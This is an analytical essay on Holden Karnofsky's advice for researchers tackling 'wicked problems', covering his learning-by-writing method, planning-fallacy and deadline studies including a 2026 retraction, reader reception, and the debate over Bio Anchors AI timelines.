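# Holden Karnofsky's "Useful Vices for Wicked Problems"

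## What the essay says and the kind of problem it addresses

*Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* is an essay of advice for researchers by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic. He published it on his blog, Cold Takes, on 12 April 2022 and cross-posted it to LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites for people interested in careful reasoning and in effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's time and money. The essay concerns broad questions that no established field covers, such as where to donate, whether civilization is declining, and whether AI could make this the most important century in human history. Karnofsky argues that careful people often fail at such questions because they are too careful. They want rigor on every subtopic, hold themselves to deadlines they made up, and wear themselves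 out. He recommends four "useful vices" to correct this: laziness, impatience, hubris and self-preservation. His evidence is his own experience and what he has seen of teammates at work.

That experience began in 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to find charities that could show how much good they did per dollar. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile page from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, GiveWell's recommendations direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Karnofsky then co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness, and was its CEO and later co-CEO. He was still there when he wrote the essay. After time as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he joined Anthropic in January 2025. There he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments for managing severe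 risks from its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI credits him with leading the development of the version released in February 2026.

The essay is the last in a series of three. In *Learning By Writing* (dated 22 February in the Cold Takes index), Karnofsky describes a method of research, and in *The Wicked Problem Experience* (2 March), he recounts how miserable the method can be. The vices are his remedy for that misery, so they make little sense without the other two essays.

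### What makes a problem wicked

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky calls a problem wicked when it is vaguely defined, with no clear goal and no clear way to know when or whether he has reached it. His main examples are what he calls minimal-trust investigations, in which a person tries to understand a question for themselves, relying little on what experts say. Every subtopic has subtopics of its own, and a person could spend a lifetime on any of them. Much of the work is therefore deciding which subtopics to skip and how deeply to explore the others. He knows of no stable rule for deciding, and he keeps changing his mind about the scope of the project while he works.

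Rittel and Webber (1973) popularized the term "wicked problem" in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, half a century before the essay. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, an urban planner, wanted to explain why scientific methods kept failing at social policy. They argued that science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, whereas policy problems are wicked, and they listed ten properties of wicked problems.

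Karnofsky's definition keeps the first two items on their list, though he does not go through the list itself. First, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Planners cannot write the problem down in full before solving it, because each idea for a solution changes what they need to know. Karnofsky describes the same thing when he complains of having to pose his question and answer it at the same time. Second, a wicked problem has no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, because the problem itself has no criterion for when they are done.

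Karnofsky drops most of what made wicked problems political. Rittel and Webber held that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, so a policy cannot be correct or false. Karnofsky's questions also involve value judgments, but he mostly assumes that evidence could prove his answers wrong. Rittel and Webber also held that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because nobody can build a freeway as an experiment and then take it back, so planners have no right to be wrong. Karnofsky assumes nearly the opposite. He thinks a published conclusion should move a conversation forward one step, and he cheerfully calls GiveWell's first product "actually pretty bad."

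That change matters a good deal because skipping steps is much easier to defend when a mistake can be fixed with a revision than when it destroys a neighborhood. Charity recommendations fall somewhere between, because GiveWell can rewrite a page but donors cannot take back what they gave based on the old version.

### Learning by writing

The method that leads Karnofsky into these problems reverses the usual order of study. Most people read until they feel entitled to an opinion. Karnofsky, in *Learning By Writing*, states an opinion almost at once and then reads only to test and revise it. He divides the process into eight steps:

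1. Pick a claim that would matter if it were true, and that might be true.
2. Read a few of the most prominent pieces for and against it, and talk to people who know more.
3. Write down a hypothesis and defend it, long before being qualified to have one.
4. List the weaknesses in that defense.
5. Choose one subquestion and read about it.
6. Revise the claim, or switch sides.
7. Go around steps 3 to 6 many times.
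8. Show a draft to other people and put their objections through the same loop.

Karnofsky's worked example is the question "has life gotten better?" He started from the claim that human history is a story of gradual, consistent improvement. For step 2, he read the relevant parts of two books by the psychologist Steven Pinker, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, and skipped the discussion of causes. He then looked for critics and mostly found people arguing that hunter-gatherers had been peaceful.

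That was enough for step 3. He wrote that life had improved throughout history, and that the best data covered only the last few centuries. He added that the evidence suggested hunter-gatherers were very violent, so one should assume that the poorly documented early periods were at the low end of the same upward trend. He stated all this more boldly than he believed it, which is part of the method, and he expects such first attempts to collapse quickly. In step 4 he found weaknesses in his argument. His charts all came from books that might be biased, he had only skimmed the critics, and he had considered only violence, while Wikipedia gave a rather rosy picture of the rest of hunter-gatherer life.

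Karnofsky argues against reviewing both sides before writing, because his question splits into a separate debate for each measure of well-being in each period, and reading about them all could go on forever. Writing down a claim first let him see which debates mattered to it. Weeks spent on any single modern chart would hardly have changed his conclusion, because there were so many others. The hunter-gatherer evidence could have overturned it, so he read about hunter-gatherers.

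Then, at step 6, he reversed himself. His new hypothesis was that hunter-gatherers had gotten important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, that agriculture had ruined them, and that humanity had been recovering ever since. He now thinks both versions were wrong. After several more rounds, he reached the narrower conclusion that gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad, though the evidence is far from conclusive. He also concluded that violence among early humans was high, probably rose further after farming began, and fell at some unknown later point.

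A person who commits to a conclusion after two books may spend the rest of the project protecting it. To guard against this, Karnofsky deliberately argues for the other side, sometimes before anything has convinced him that his own side is wrong. This worked in the example, where he changed his headline several times, but he chose the example himself. He also admits that it is hard to notice when a hypothesis has changed and to stay open to a radical change of direction.

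Spotting weaknesses and giving up a favorite view (steps 4 and 6) are hard in a familiar way, because they require honesty. Step 3 instead requires always having a hypothesis and restating it whenever it changes. Karnofsky calls the combined work of steps 3 and 6 hypothesis rearticulation, which means replacing a claim he cannot defend with one that he can defend and that still matters. His projects stall at this point. Most of the replacements that come to mind are either so strong that defending them well would take too much work, or so weak that nobody would have a reason to care. More reading does not settle which claim to make, and he can lose weeks looking for it.

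### One web page in 2007

Karnofsky illustrates the stall with a page from GiveWell's first website. GiveWell had invited charities to apply for $25,000 grants, on condition that it could publish their application materials. It had picked its winner and only needed a page explaining what the recommendations did and did not mean. One morning Karnofsky described the page to Hassenfeld, who told him to write it, and he sat down to do so.

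Karnofsky's first draft presented GiveWell's research as a search for the charity that could save the most lives per dollar. This was too strong, because GiveWell had not compared its applicants with organizations outside its scope, such as those doing cancer research. He tried narrowing this to the charity with the highest rigorously *demonstrated* number of lives saved per dollar, and then reread what GiveWell had written about its first choice. All the reports on that charity's impact were internal, and neither its sales figures nor its surveys conclusively demonstrated an effect. GiveWell had admitted to less confidence in it than in two charities ranked below it, and had put it first because it looked more cost-effective. But it was probably not the most cost-effective charity GiveWell had examined.

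So Karnofsky instead wrote down exactly what had happened. GiveWell had arbitrarily chosen to focus on saving lives in Africa. It emailed 107 organizations, 59 replied, and it chose 12 finalists. Population Services International, a health charity, impressed the founders most. The draft also conceded that the best charities were probably not the ones that would spend hours on an application cold-emailed by an unknown funder, and that the final choice was largely a matter of taste. This version was scrupulously honest but too weak. When Karnofsky reread it, he wondered why anyone would want what the founders had spent a year on.

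He arrived at the third claim after giving up for a while and sleeping on it. He now wrote that GiveWell's top charities were those with "verifiable, demonstrated impact" and room for more funding, ranked by estimated cost-effectiveness. The facts had not changed since the second draft. He admits that the chosen charities stood out largely because they had answered the email, but he had now found a property that set them apart and that donors might care about.

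The new wording raised another doubt, since some of the 48 charities that never replied might also have had good evidence, and Karnofsky spent weeks trying to check their websites. In hindsight, he thought he had only needed to sidestep the points he was struggling to establish. A skeptic could also object that "demonstrated" is too generous a word for a charity whose surveys, by GiveWell's own account, did not conclusively demonstrate an impact. Rearticulating a claim is honest only if the new claim is true as worded, and a tired writer who has just found acceptable wording is poorly placed to judge that.

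Karnofsky reconstructed this story from memory many years later, adapting a private document that colleagues had found comforting, and he warns that it is probably not literally accurate. It is best read as an illustration of how a claim can fail in both directions, and as weak evidence about what GiveWell did in 2007.

The claim had sounded fine when Karnofsky discussed it with Hassenfeld, because the two shared premises that outsiders did not. When writing for outsiders, he could argue for those premises, which often meant a huge amount of extra work; weaken the case until it depressed him; or reframe the exercise. The general lesson he draws, which leads into the vices, is that reframing is the right answer more often than one would think. A conscientious person tends to do the extra work instead.

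### From Larry Wall's virtues to Karnofsky's vices

The idea of praising faults comes from Larry Wall, who created the programming language Perl and named laziness, impatience and hubris as the three great virtues of a programmer. The blog post *The Three Virtues* reproduces his definitions from the manual *Programming Perl*. Laziness makes programmers work hard to reduce the total effort, by writing labor-saving tools and documenting them so that nobody asks questions. Impatience is their anger at a slow computer, and it drives them to write programs that anticipate what users need. Hubris is "excessive pride, the sort of thing Zeus zaps you for," and it makes programmers write and maintain code that other people will not want to criticize.

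Wall's joke is that laziness, impatience and hubris are really forms of diligence. His lazy programmer works harder today to save work later, and his proud one keeps higher standards than anyone asked for. Karnofsky says he is extending this framework "a bit," but he reverses much of it. His laziness means leaving a hard question unresolved and changing the thesis so that it no longer depends on the answer. For example, "these are the best charities" becomes "these are the best charities by the following imperfect criteria." His impatience is directed at the researcher instead of the machine. He wants people who are halfway through a pile of studies on wells to stop and ask why wells matter to the larger goal. His hubris is for writers who have just found a fault in their work, whereas Wall's aims at work that nobody can fault. It is a stubborn belief that one has something useful to say,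 even after losing track of what it is.

The fourth vice, self-preservation, has no counterpart among Wall's three. Karnofsky advises researchers who have fallen behind, or who face a problem that looks impossible, to back away from heroic effort and return later, probably to solve a different problem from the one they had in mind. This addition makes his list closer to real vice than Wall's, because much of the advice amounts to doing less.

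In "Diligence, Patience, and Humility," an essay O'Reilly published in 1999, Wall set three opposite virtues beside his first three and held that a single community could embrace both sets. Karnofsky goes further and puts the ordinary virtues first. In his last section, "Be virtuous first!", he warns that the vices alone will not take anyone very far. Without open-mindedness, self-criticism and the hard work of understanding, it is easy to write down a belief, cite some evidence one has not examined, and publish. He thinks the vast majority of people who "investigate" important questions do this, and that advice for the average person would need a very different emphasis.

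Karnofsky's first hurdle is being determined to examine the strongest parts of both sides in detail, with minimal trust, and to write up the findings with reasoning transparency, so that readers can see what a conclusion rests on and how confident its author is. The vices are for people who clear that hurdle and then keep going until they hurt themselves. He offers no test for identifying these people. The closest he comes is saying that they punish themselves for missing unrealistic, self-imposed deadlines on impossible assignments. Careless people also miss deadlines and feel bad about it, so readers who recognize this habit in themselves still have to judge, without much help from the essay, whether the cause is too much rigor or too little.

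## Impatience, hubris and self-preservation: managing the plan, the schedule and morale

### Impatience

Changing a thesis to avoid a hard question, which is what Karnofsky means by laziness, saves work only if the researcher notices early that the thesis needs changing. Impatience, in Karnofsky's sense, is the habit of stopping to check. He advises people working on wicked problems to avoid flow, the energized absorption in which a person loses track of time, and credits the point to Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy. He suggests a "Harrison Bergeron state" instead, after the Kurt Vonnegut story in which the government makes clever people wear earpieces that blast noise to interrupt their thoughts. He reasons that rethinking the goal is among the most productive things anyone can do on such a problem, and that people in a state of flow don't do it.

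Karnofsky doesn't consider how the interruptions might hurt the work. He says he often writes the last fourteen pages of a fifteen-page draft in four hours, which sounds a lot like flow. The advice makes most sense before writers have settled on a claim, when they may be absorbed in the wrong piece and making excellent progress on it.

Karnofsky recommends that researchers work from a complete outline between interruptions, and that they write it as soon as possible after starting. It sets out what the researcher expects to show, for example, that the best evidence of one type supports A, the best evidence of another type supports B, and A and B together support C. Ideally, someone else has read it and agreed that the piece would be valuable if every step held up. The outline is a guess and should keep changing. When a step fails, the researcher revises the outline and asks whether the whole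 plan still looks good.

When a step seems doubtful, it is natural to investigate it at once, as Karnofsky did in 2007 when he checked other charities' websites. Going back to the outline first might have saved him weeks. But a reader who approves an outline has agreed only that the argument would be worth having if it were true, so outlines expose claims that are too weak much sooner than claims that are false.

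Another tip from Cotra concerns gaps in a draft. Writers who reach a difficult point tend to type "[to do]" and move on. This leaves them a task of unknown size, and the point may fail after other sections have come to depend on it. Karnofsky would rather they "duct tape" the gap by writing the shortest version of what they currently believe. If they reread the piece later and don't feel the need for more, they can leave it alone. But a duct-taped gap is harder to spot than a "[to do]" because the sentence looks finished, and its writer is the person least likely to notice that it needs support. It would be safer to say in the text that the point is a guess.

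### Forty-eight websites

The 2007 search shows why Karnofsky also wants researchers to keep re-estimating when they will finish. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, he says he had 48 charities to check and got through 6 in the first hour, a rate at which the whole list would take 8 hours. Then he came to a water charity whose site had a map of its wells and references to academic literature, which he started reading. Two weeks later he had finished only 10 more charities. That made 16, a third of the list, so the whole job would take six weeks, with four still to go. The first 6 charities had taken ten minutes each, and the next 10 had taken about eight hours each, assuming a forty-hour week.

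Karnofsky recommends ignoring the date the researcher hoped for and assuming that the remaining sections will go at about the pace of the finished ones. He worries about people who study their first two or three subquestions in great depth and don't notice that the same depth everywhere would take years. The researcher in the example did extrapolate from his pace, but his first estimate was about thirty times too small because there happened to be nothing worth reading about the first six sites. One early estimate is unreliable when the items vary this widely, so it helps to repeat it. A new estimate after a day or two of reading about wells would have revealed the problem well before the end of the second week.

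Karnofsky cites no psychological studies for his advice, but psychologists have studied this kind of optimism. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honors theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days. Students who predicted later dates did generally finish later. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists other studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work tasks.

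In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested whether thinking about the past would make students' predictions more accurate. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished were still too optimistic, predicting 5.3 days on average and taking 6.3. Another group also worked out what date their usual habits implied for this assignment, and described how they might end up finishing then. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. But their individual predictions were still off by about two days, like everyone else's, because the exercise had replaced some guesses that were too early with guesses that were too late.

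Karnofsky's calculation resembles that exercise because it uses a record of past work to estimate when the present project will be finished. The experiment suggests that the calculation should reduce optimism without making any one forecast precise. The thesis study matches his projects more closely, since a thesis is large and the ones studied had no external deadline. But the students were nearly done and knew what a finished thesis looked like. Someone who may still change the question next week has less information and will probably predict less accurately.

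### Asking someone else

Karnofsky thinks the ideal way to interrupt oneself is to keep messaging a colleague who knows the topic and has done similar work. One might admit that the arguments for a point aren't very good, or ask whether another point deserves a deep investigation. He also recommends telling the colleague about dread one can't explain, which he says many people hesitate to do. The colleague is less attached to the original plan, and is more likely to ask how long such work usually takes than to ask for a heroic effort.

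At GiveWell, Hassenfeld played this part. Karnofsky guesses that he did things three times as thoroughly as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thoroughly as he himself had wanted, so their initial preferences differed by a factor of nine. He calls this "a nice compromise," but doesn't say how he knows that the right level of thoroughness was in the middle.

Buehler and colleagues also gave 123 observers information about students who were doing the computer tutorial, including each student's deadline and own prediction. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems, but their forecasts were no more accurate. A colleague may therefore replace optimism with too much pessimism. However, these observers were strangers working from written information, so they could not ask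 whether a section needs to exist, which is the most useful thing a colleague does.

Check-ins also require trust, especially when someone has to tell a manager that the work can't be done as agreed. Karnofsky admits this and asks managers to start from a nonjudgmental attitude. For people working alone, he suggests imagining an outsider who interrupts with comments. This is probably weaker than a real check-in, because the students who merely recalled their own habits had the relevant facts and still didn't use them.

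### Hubris

All this checking can leave a researcher with a draft full of caveats and a suspicion that any expert would find it trivial. The researcher may then be tempted to do a frantic round of research to make the piece more impressive. Karnofsky recommends treating the value of one's view as "an almost axiomatic backdrop" once the view has developed a bit. He tells discouraged writers to explain why they already hold their view, without hunting for new support. He adds that if their work so far were worthless, they would never have felt pulled to write it.

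That last inference is weak. Anger, vanity and promises to editors all pull people to write, and cranks feel the pull very strongly. Nearly everyone with a half-finished draft felt some pull to begin it, so the feeling can't be used to tell good drafts from bad ones. The draft may also have changed since. Karnofsky was drawn to write his 2007 page by the thought that GiveWell had found the most cost-effective charities, and he had to give up that claim.

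The idea is more useful as a working assumption. A writer who stops asking whether the piece is worth anything can ask a question they can answer, which is what extra research is worth the time. If the assumption is wrong, the result is usually some wasted weeks and a dull essay, provided that somebody outside the project reads the draft before anyone acts on it.

### Deadlines

Karnofsky thinks researchers without a deadline will do everything in too much depth and take "roughly forever." He thinks a deadline is probably based on a bad guess, though, and that researchers who make it a point of pride will go into a shame spiral if they miss it. He learned this from GiveWell's first launch. He and Hassenfeld felt they absolutely had to publish recommendations in five causes by Thanksgiving 2007 (22 November). As the date approached, they pulled all-nighters, moved planned work into "Questions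 for further investigation," and finally hoped to get just one cause out in time. They published "Saving lives in Africa" on 6 December and global poverty later. They planned to release the three American causes in January, but he believes they did so in about May.

He says they missed the deadline because they had no idea how much work lay ahead, not because they were idle. His remedy is to treat an early deadline as a "deadline to have a better deadline." Suppose a researcher guesses that a project will be done by July 1. By then, they have covered a third of their subquestions and can see that the rest would take until September 1. That is too long, so they cut the project down.

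GiveWell's experience suggests that the better deadline may not be very reliable either. By December the founders knew how long one cause had taken, but they still missed their January target by about four months.

Karnofsky likes to set "comically aggressive" first deadlines, and he plans from the start to forgive himself for missing them. He might plan to finish after thirty hours of writing even though he knows a first draft is months away, because acting as if only the writing remains makes him spell out his premises. Such deadlines work only if he keeps them separate from his real forecast and gives the forecast to anyone who depends on the date. Wanting to be fast seems to make people worse forecasters. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, which draws on existing experiments, reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces their optimism and paying them for speed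 increases it.

Until recently, the best-known evidence that deadlines improve work came from Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. In one study, 99 professionals in two classes of an MIT course wrote three short papers. The class that chose its own deadlines got lower grades than the class given evenly spaced ones. In another, 60 students looked for errors in three texts, earning ten cents per error found and losing a dollar for each day they were late. Those with weekly deadlines did best, followed by those who set their own, then those with a single deadline at the end.

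The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The economists Hyndman and Bisin had already failed to reproduce the proofreading result in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2025), which recruited 124 participants and doubled the pay. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so, but the type of deadline made no detectable difference to errors found, lateness or earnings. Fewer than half of the participants handed in all three texts, which makes the comparison less reliable, though an earlier run with 120 people had given much the same result.

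Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that someone had tampered with the original data or made them up. They found that 18 of the 20 people in the single-deadline group matched another participant who caught exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found 13 altered grades in the class that chose its own deadlines, 12 of them in the direction that favored the paper's hypothesis. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, accepted the findings and asked for the retraction. Ariely (2026) wrote in *An Update* that he could not answer the questions about the data from his records or memory.

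The evidence still supports the claims that people like to set deadlines for themselves and that deadlines affect when they finish. When Buehler and colleagues assigned deadlines for the computer tutorial, students given one week finished after 4.3 days, and those given two weeks finished after 9.1. Evidence that deadlines improve the work is missing, and deadlines may prevent some people from completing it. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment in which Burger and colleagues offered people $95 for 75 hours of studying over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to meet weekly minimums.

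This fits Karnofsky's view that a project needs some deadline but that a strict one can do harm. The experiments don't test his main reason for setting deadlines, which is to make people cut and reframe their projects, because participants couldn't shorten the texts or change the question.

### Hours that produce nothing

Even a sensible schedule will include days when nothing gets done. Karnofsky says that when he drafts a 15-page document, he often spends 4 hours trying and failing to write the first paragraph, then writes it in 1 hour. He spends another hour failing to continue, an hour writing the rest of the first page, and 4 hours writing the other 14 pages. If anyone interrupts him during the first 4 hours, he tells them he is working.

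That makes 11 hours, 5 of them with nothing to show. The example also doesn't fit well with his advice about pace. After 7 hours he has one page, so the calculation he recommends would predict 105 hours for the whole draft. His early pace here is far too slow to be representative, whereas with the websites it was far too fast. Extrapolation works when the pieces of work are similar, as in reading through subquestions, but not when most of the difficulty is working out what to say.

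Karnofsky therefore recommends some arrogance about unproductive days. He imagines someone who cleared a day for a project and played video games for nine hours, but who was in a similar state the last five times and each time recovered and finished on time. He thinks this person can conclude that they are doing great. The inference is reasonable given that record. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating chances from a short record, someone who has succeeded five times out of five has a six in seven chance of succeeding again.

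A beginner has no record, so the same formula gives them a one in two chance. Karnofsky partly concedes this when he says that the attitude is feasible especially after a few completed projects. Beginners could use the record of more experienced colleagues, but those colleagues are the ones who recovered and stayed in the job. Experienced researchers may also overrate their own records. Students in the tutorial experiment who finished late tended to blame causes they considered temporary, and a researcher who does the same may not count an abandoned project as a failure.

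He also calls this unproductive time "incubation," psychologists' term for setting a problem aside and coming back to it. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of 117 studies and found that it helps a little, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. The benefit was larger for tasks with many possible answers and when people had worked on the problem longer before the break. It was smaller when they did something mentally demanding during the break.

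Finding a new claim to replace a failed one is a task with many possible answers, so the result gives Karnofsky some support. But his example of what he does when he stalls is playing Super Meat Boy, a notoriously difficult video game, and a less demanding activity, such as washing the dishes, might work better. The laboratory studies also typically use short puzzles and breaks of minutes or hours, so they don't show that a researcher who avoids a project for a week is incubating anything, particularly one who hasn't yet done much work on it.

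### Self-preservation

People who have lost a week this way often try to make up for it by working heroically. Karnofsky is "basically totally against this." He thinks that when Superman finds that his rival has kryptonite, which takes away his powers, he should fly away as fast as possible, even if onlookers call him a coward, because he could be useful in many other places. Similarly, a researcher's next task may seem frightening because it is a bad idea that needs rethinking.

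It can be hard to tell whether dread is a good reason to avoid a task. A task may be frightening because it is hard and necessary, or because it might prove the thesis wrong, and a researcher who avoids those tasks will produce bad work. Karnofsky's best safeguard is checking in with a colleague, who can help work out where the dread comes from.

His own sprints support his view fairly well. Two weeks into the website search, he resolved to finish in one more week and got from a third of the list to 60%. He covered about 13 sites that week, up from an average of 8, but still had 19 to go in a search he later thought he could have avoided. His all-nighters before Thanksgiving produced one cause out of five, two weeks late.

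He recommends "jogging" instead of sprinting, and considers it fully compatible with trying to finish as fast as possible. His target is to get something done, however little, on 95% of days and in every week. This makes more sense as a rule for days when a person is supposed to be working, because he also tells people to take plenty of vacation. Applied to the whole calendar, it would allow only about 18 days off a year, including weekends, and never a full week. None of the experiments above compares steady work with sprints, so the case for jogging rests on his experience.

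Karnofsky's advice about vacation is for effective altruists who feel morally obliged to be as productive as possible. He tells them to plan on saving the world as "schmoes." They should expect to work normal hours, get distracted, take time off and have a life outside work, about as much as other highly productive people do. He thinks that if effective altruists have an outsized impact, it will come mostly from their unusual questions and goals, and he sees himself as "basically like a hedge fund guy but doing more valuable stuff."

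An effective altruist could reply that the two advantages multiply. If the question is ten times as important, an extra hour spent on it is worth ten times as much, which is a reason to work harder. Karnofsky's argument also depends on the claim that people who plan on heroic effort end up doing less, because they set impossible standards and then lose time to guilt. That is plausible, and it would explain why he also treats ordinary productivity as a standard to live up to, but he does not estimate how often it happens. He also uses hedge funds as an example of normal working hours, although people there often work unusually long hours.

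## How readers received the essay and how its advice has fared

Karnofsky's evidence is mostly his own experience, so it helps to know whether the advice has worked for anyone else. Many readers liked the essay, but far fewer have reported what happened when they followed its advice.

### The vote on LessWrong

Every year, LessWrong members vote on the best posts from an earlier year. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that members nominated 579 of the 5,330 posts from 2022 in the first round. The 363 posts with at least two votes could then receive written reviews, and the 168 that got at least one review went into the final vote. In the final vote, 333 people each had a budget of 500 points to rate posts as good (+1), important (+4) or extremely important (+9), or to vote against them.

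*Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* came 37th on LessWrong's list, where it appears as number 36 because the numbering starts at 0. It was therefore among the top 50, which LessWrong honors on a separate page. *Learning By Writing* came 45th and *The Wicked Problem Experience* 63rd.

The essay finished in the top 1% of the year's posts and the top quarter of the finalists. Its rank among the finalists is more informative, because most of the other posts never reached the final vote. The finalists averaged about 30 votes each, so a few enthusiastic voters could have moved a post several places.

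The vote shows that committed members still valued the essay more than a year after it came out. Voters did not have to try the advice first, and Karnofsky's reputation as a major funder may have won the essay some votes.

### What readers did with it

A researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, commented on Karnofsky's LessWrong post that it was one of the few resources that had helped them learn to do research. The post mostly described things the researcher already did, but it gave them the confidence to continue with alignment full time. A reviewer who gave all three essays +4 found Karnofsky's series directly useful, and wrote that *The Wicked Problem Experience* had validated their approach to a post about how scientists discovered the laws of nature.

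Commenters on the EA Forum were just as warm. An AI governance researcher thought the essay might be the most useful thing they had read all year. A blogger who often felt their drafts were worthless learned from it to keep narrowing the question, and to stop work on a hopeless day and come back later.

Reassurance can greatly help someone who is about to give up, but careless researchers might find the essay reassuring too. These readers mostly recognized themselves in it, and their comments can't show whether they were right to do so.

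Readers who planned to change their habits had less to report. The most detailed plan came from a graduate student who reviewed Karnofsky's *The Wicked Problem Experience* together with its companion. The student proposed to start each project by aiming for conclusions in which a reasonably smart person would need about ten hours to find a substantial flaw. Karnofsky rates the rigor of a conclusion by how many hours a critic would need to show that it is significantly wrong or overconfident. He had given ten hours as the first level GiveWell needed to reach, and the student made it a general rule. The student was also eager to get PhD advisors' approval for an outline of the evidence before collecting any, but hadn't yet tried this. Two years after first reading *Learning By Writing*, another reader admitted that they had meant to use its method but never had, though it still looked good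 "on paper."

The governance researcher asked how to get useful comments on rough drafts, and wondered about labeling them as hot takes that need strong counterarguments, not help with small details. Another reader recommended watching members of the intended audience read a draft over a video call, because their objections often differ from those the writer expects. This would have helped in 2007, when Hassenfeld approved a claim that made sense only to someone who shared his and Karnofsky's premises.

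A LessWrong curator who recommended *The Wicked Problem Experience* complained that people often swap a real problem for an easier one, and looked forward to Karnofsky's advice on doing better. Six weeks later, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky recommended, among other things, making that swap deliberately.

### Is choosing a charity a wicked problem?

The sharpest challenge on the EA Forum was to Karnofsky's main example, finding good global health charities. One reader suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that this isn't a wicked problem at all. Donors could look up the research on global health priorities, use rules of thumb to pick the best interventions, find charities that carry them out, and ask which could do more with extra money. According to the reader, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had identified the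 Against Malaria Foundation much faster than GiveWell did. The reader also said that the philosopher Peter Singer had done fairly limited research and still made recommendations that seemed not much worse than GiveWell's.

The person who replied, apparently Karnofsky, disputed both examples. He suggested that Giving What We Can had probably taken the malaria charity from GiveWell, since it could otherwise have picked another bed net charity. He also said Singer generally hadn't recommended GiveWell's favorites until GiveWell did. But he conceded that Giving What We Can had probably found another good charity, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, before GiveWell, and that a quick approach often gets people part of the way. He mainly argued that details matter more as more money depends on them, and that quick methods are easier to game. A charity that knows which rule of thumb donors use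 can learn to score well on it without helping more people.

This is a good defense of slow research, but a problem can deserve slow research without being wicked. The reader's shortcut begins with research on global health, so a donor who uses it has already decided to improve health in poor countries as cheaply as possible. GiveWell hadn't made that decision in 2007, when its five causes included education and job opportunities in the United States. Much of the difficulty lay in choosing what to compare, and once a donor has chosen, quick rules can do fairly well.

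GiveWell's early results also give the skeptic some support. Its first product, which Karnofsky admits was poor, shared no top charities and very little methodology with the version that, a few years later, first satisfied donors and brought charities substantial donations. The founders surely learned something by finishing the first product, but nobody can tell from this one case whether they would have learned less by publishing a quick list and improving it.

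### Advice for thousand-page reports

Few people seem to have built on the essay outside comment threads, and there is little substantial criticism of it from 2023 to 2026. The clearest use came within three weeks of publication from Luke Muehlhauser, who was not an independent judge because he worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy. His *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022) is for people writing reports that give a best-guess numerical answer to a big question about AI strategy, such as when AI will transform the world. He calls this work "wicked" and, for the research process, refers readers to Karnofsky's three essays and an earlier one on minimal-trust investigations. He similarly advises researchers to tackle the big question directly, share scrappy drafts early, and avoid long detours that are unlikely to change the conclusion.

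The reports Muehlhauser has in mind are very long. Open Philanthropy's series on when transformative AI will arrive is about 1,185 pages, and his own report on consciousness is about 485. He thinks that a one-off paper of under 100 pages typically adds little to strategic understanding, although one of his three examples is about 90 pages. He prefers projects that often take one to five years of full-time work. A researcher can finish a project of this size only by skipping steps.

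One commenter doubted that anyone should set out to write a single long report, and preferred short papers that others could criticize along the way. They pointed out that Saif Khan's research on semiconductor supply chains, which Muehlhauser had held up as a model, developed this way. The reply was that short papers can add up when one author or team writes them all, because the background knowledge carries over, but that this almost never works when different authors build on each other's work.

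The disagreement matters for Karnofsky's advice because he is content to publish an imperfect answer if it moves a conversation forward. If other people rarely manage to build on such answers, most of the benefit goes to the author, who has to keep working on the subject long enough to use it.

### A debate about noise

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors (Bio Anchors), which is on Muehlhauser's list, has since been tested fairly severely. In a footnote to the essay, Karnofsky says that critics of a report that claims little rigor often have to show that its evidence is "basically noise," and he links to a "long debate" about whether this is true of a key input to his views on AI. The footnote doesn't name the input, but it is almost certainly Bio Anchors. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky calls the report's method the biggest influence on his AI timelines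 apart from his trust in other people's views.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using guides from biology, including the computation a human brain performs and all the computation animals' brains performed during evolution. She then projected when better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make this affordable. Her median date was about 2050.

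Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, thought the comparison was worthless. He argued that engineers would use computation so differently from brains or evolution that biology couldn't show when human-level AI would arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He also noted that 2050 was exactly 30 years away, and that according to an old joke, AI forecasters always predict 30 years. The report's many caveats didn't reassure him, because he thought a long and careful document would give authority to numbers that its author should have thrown out.

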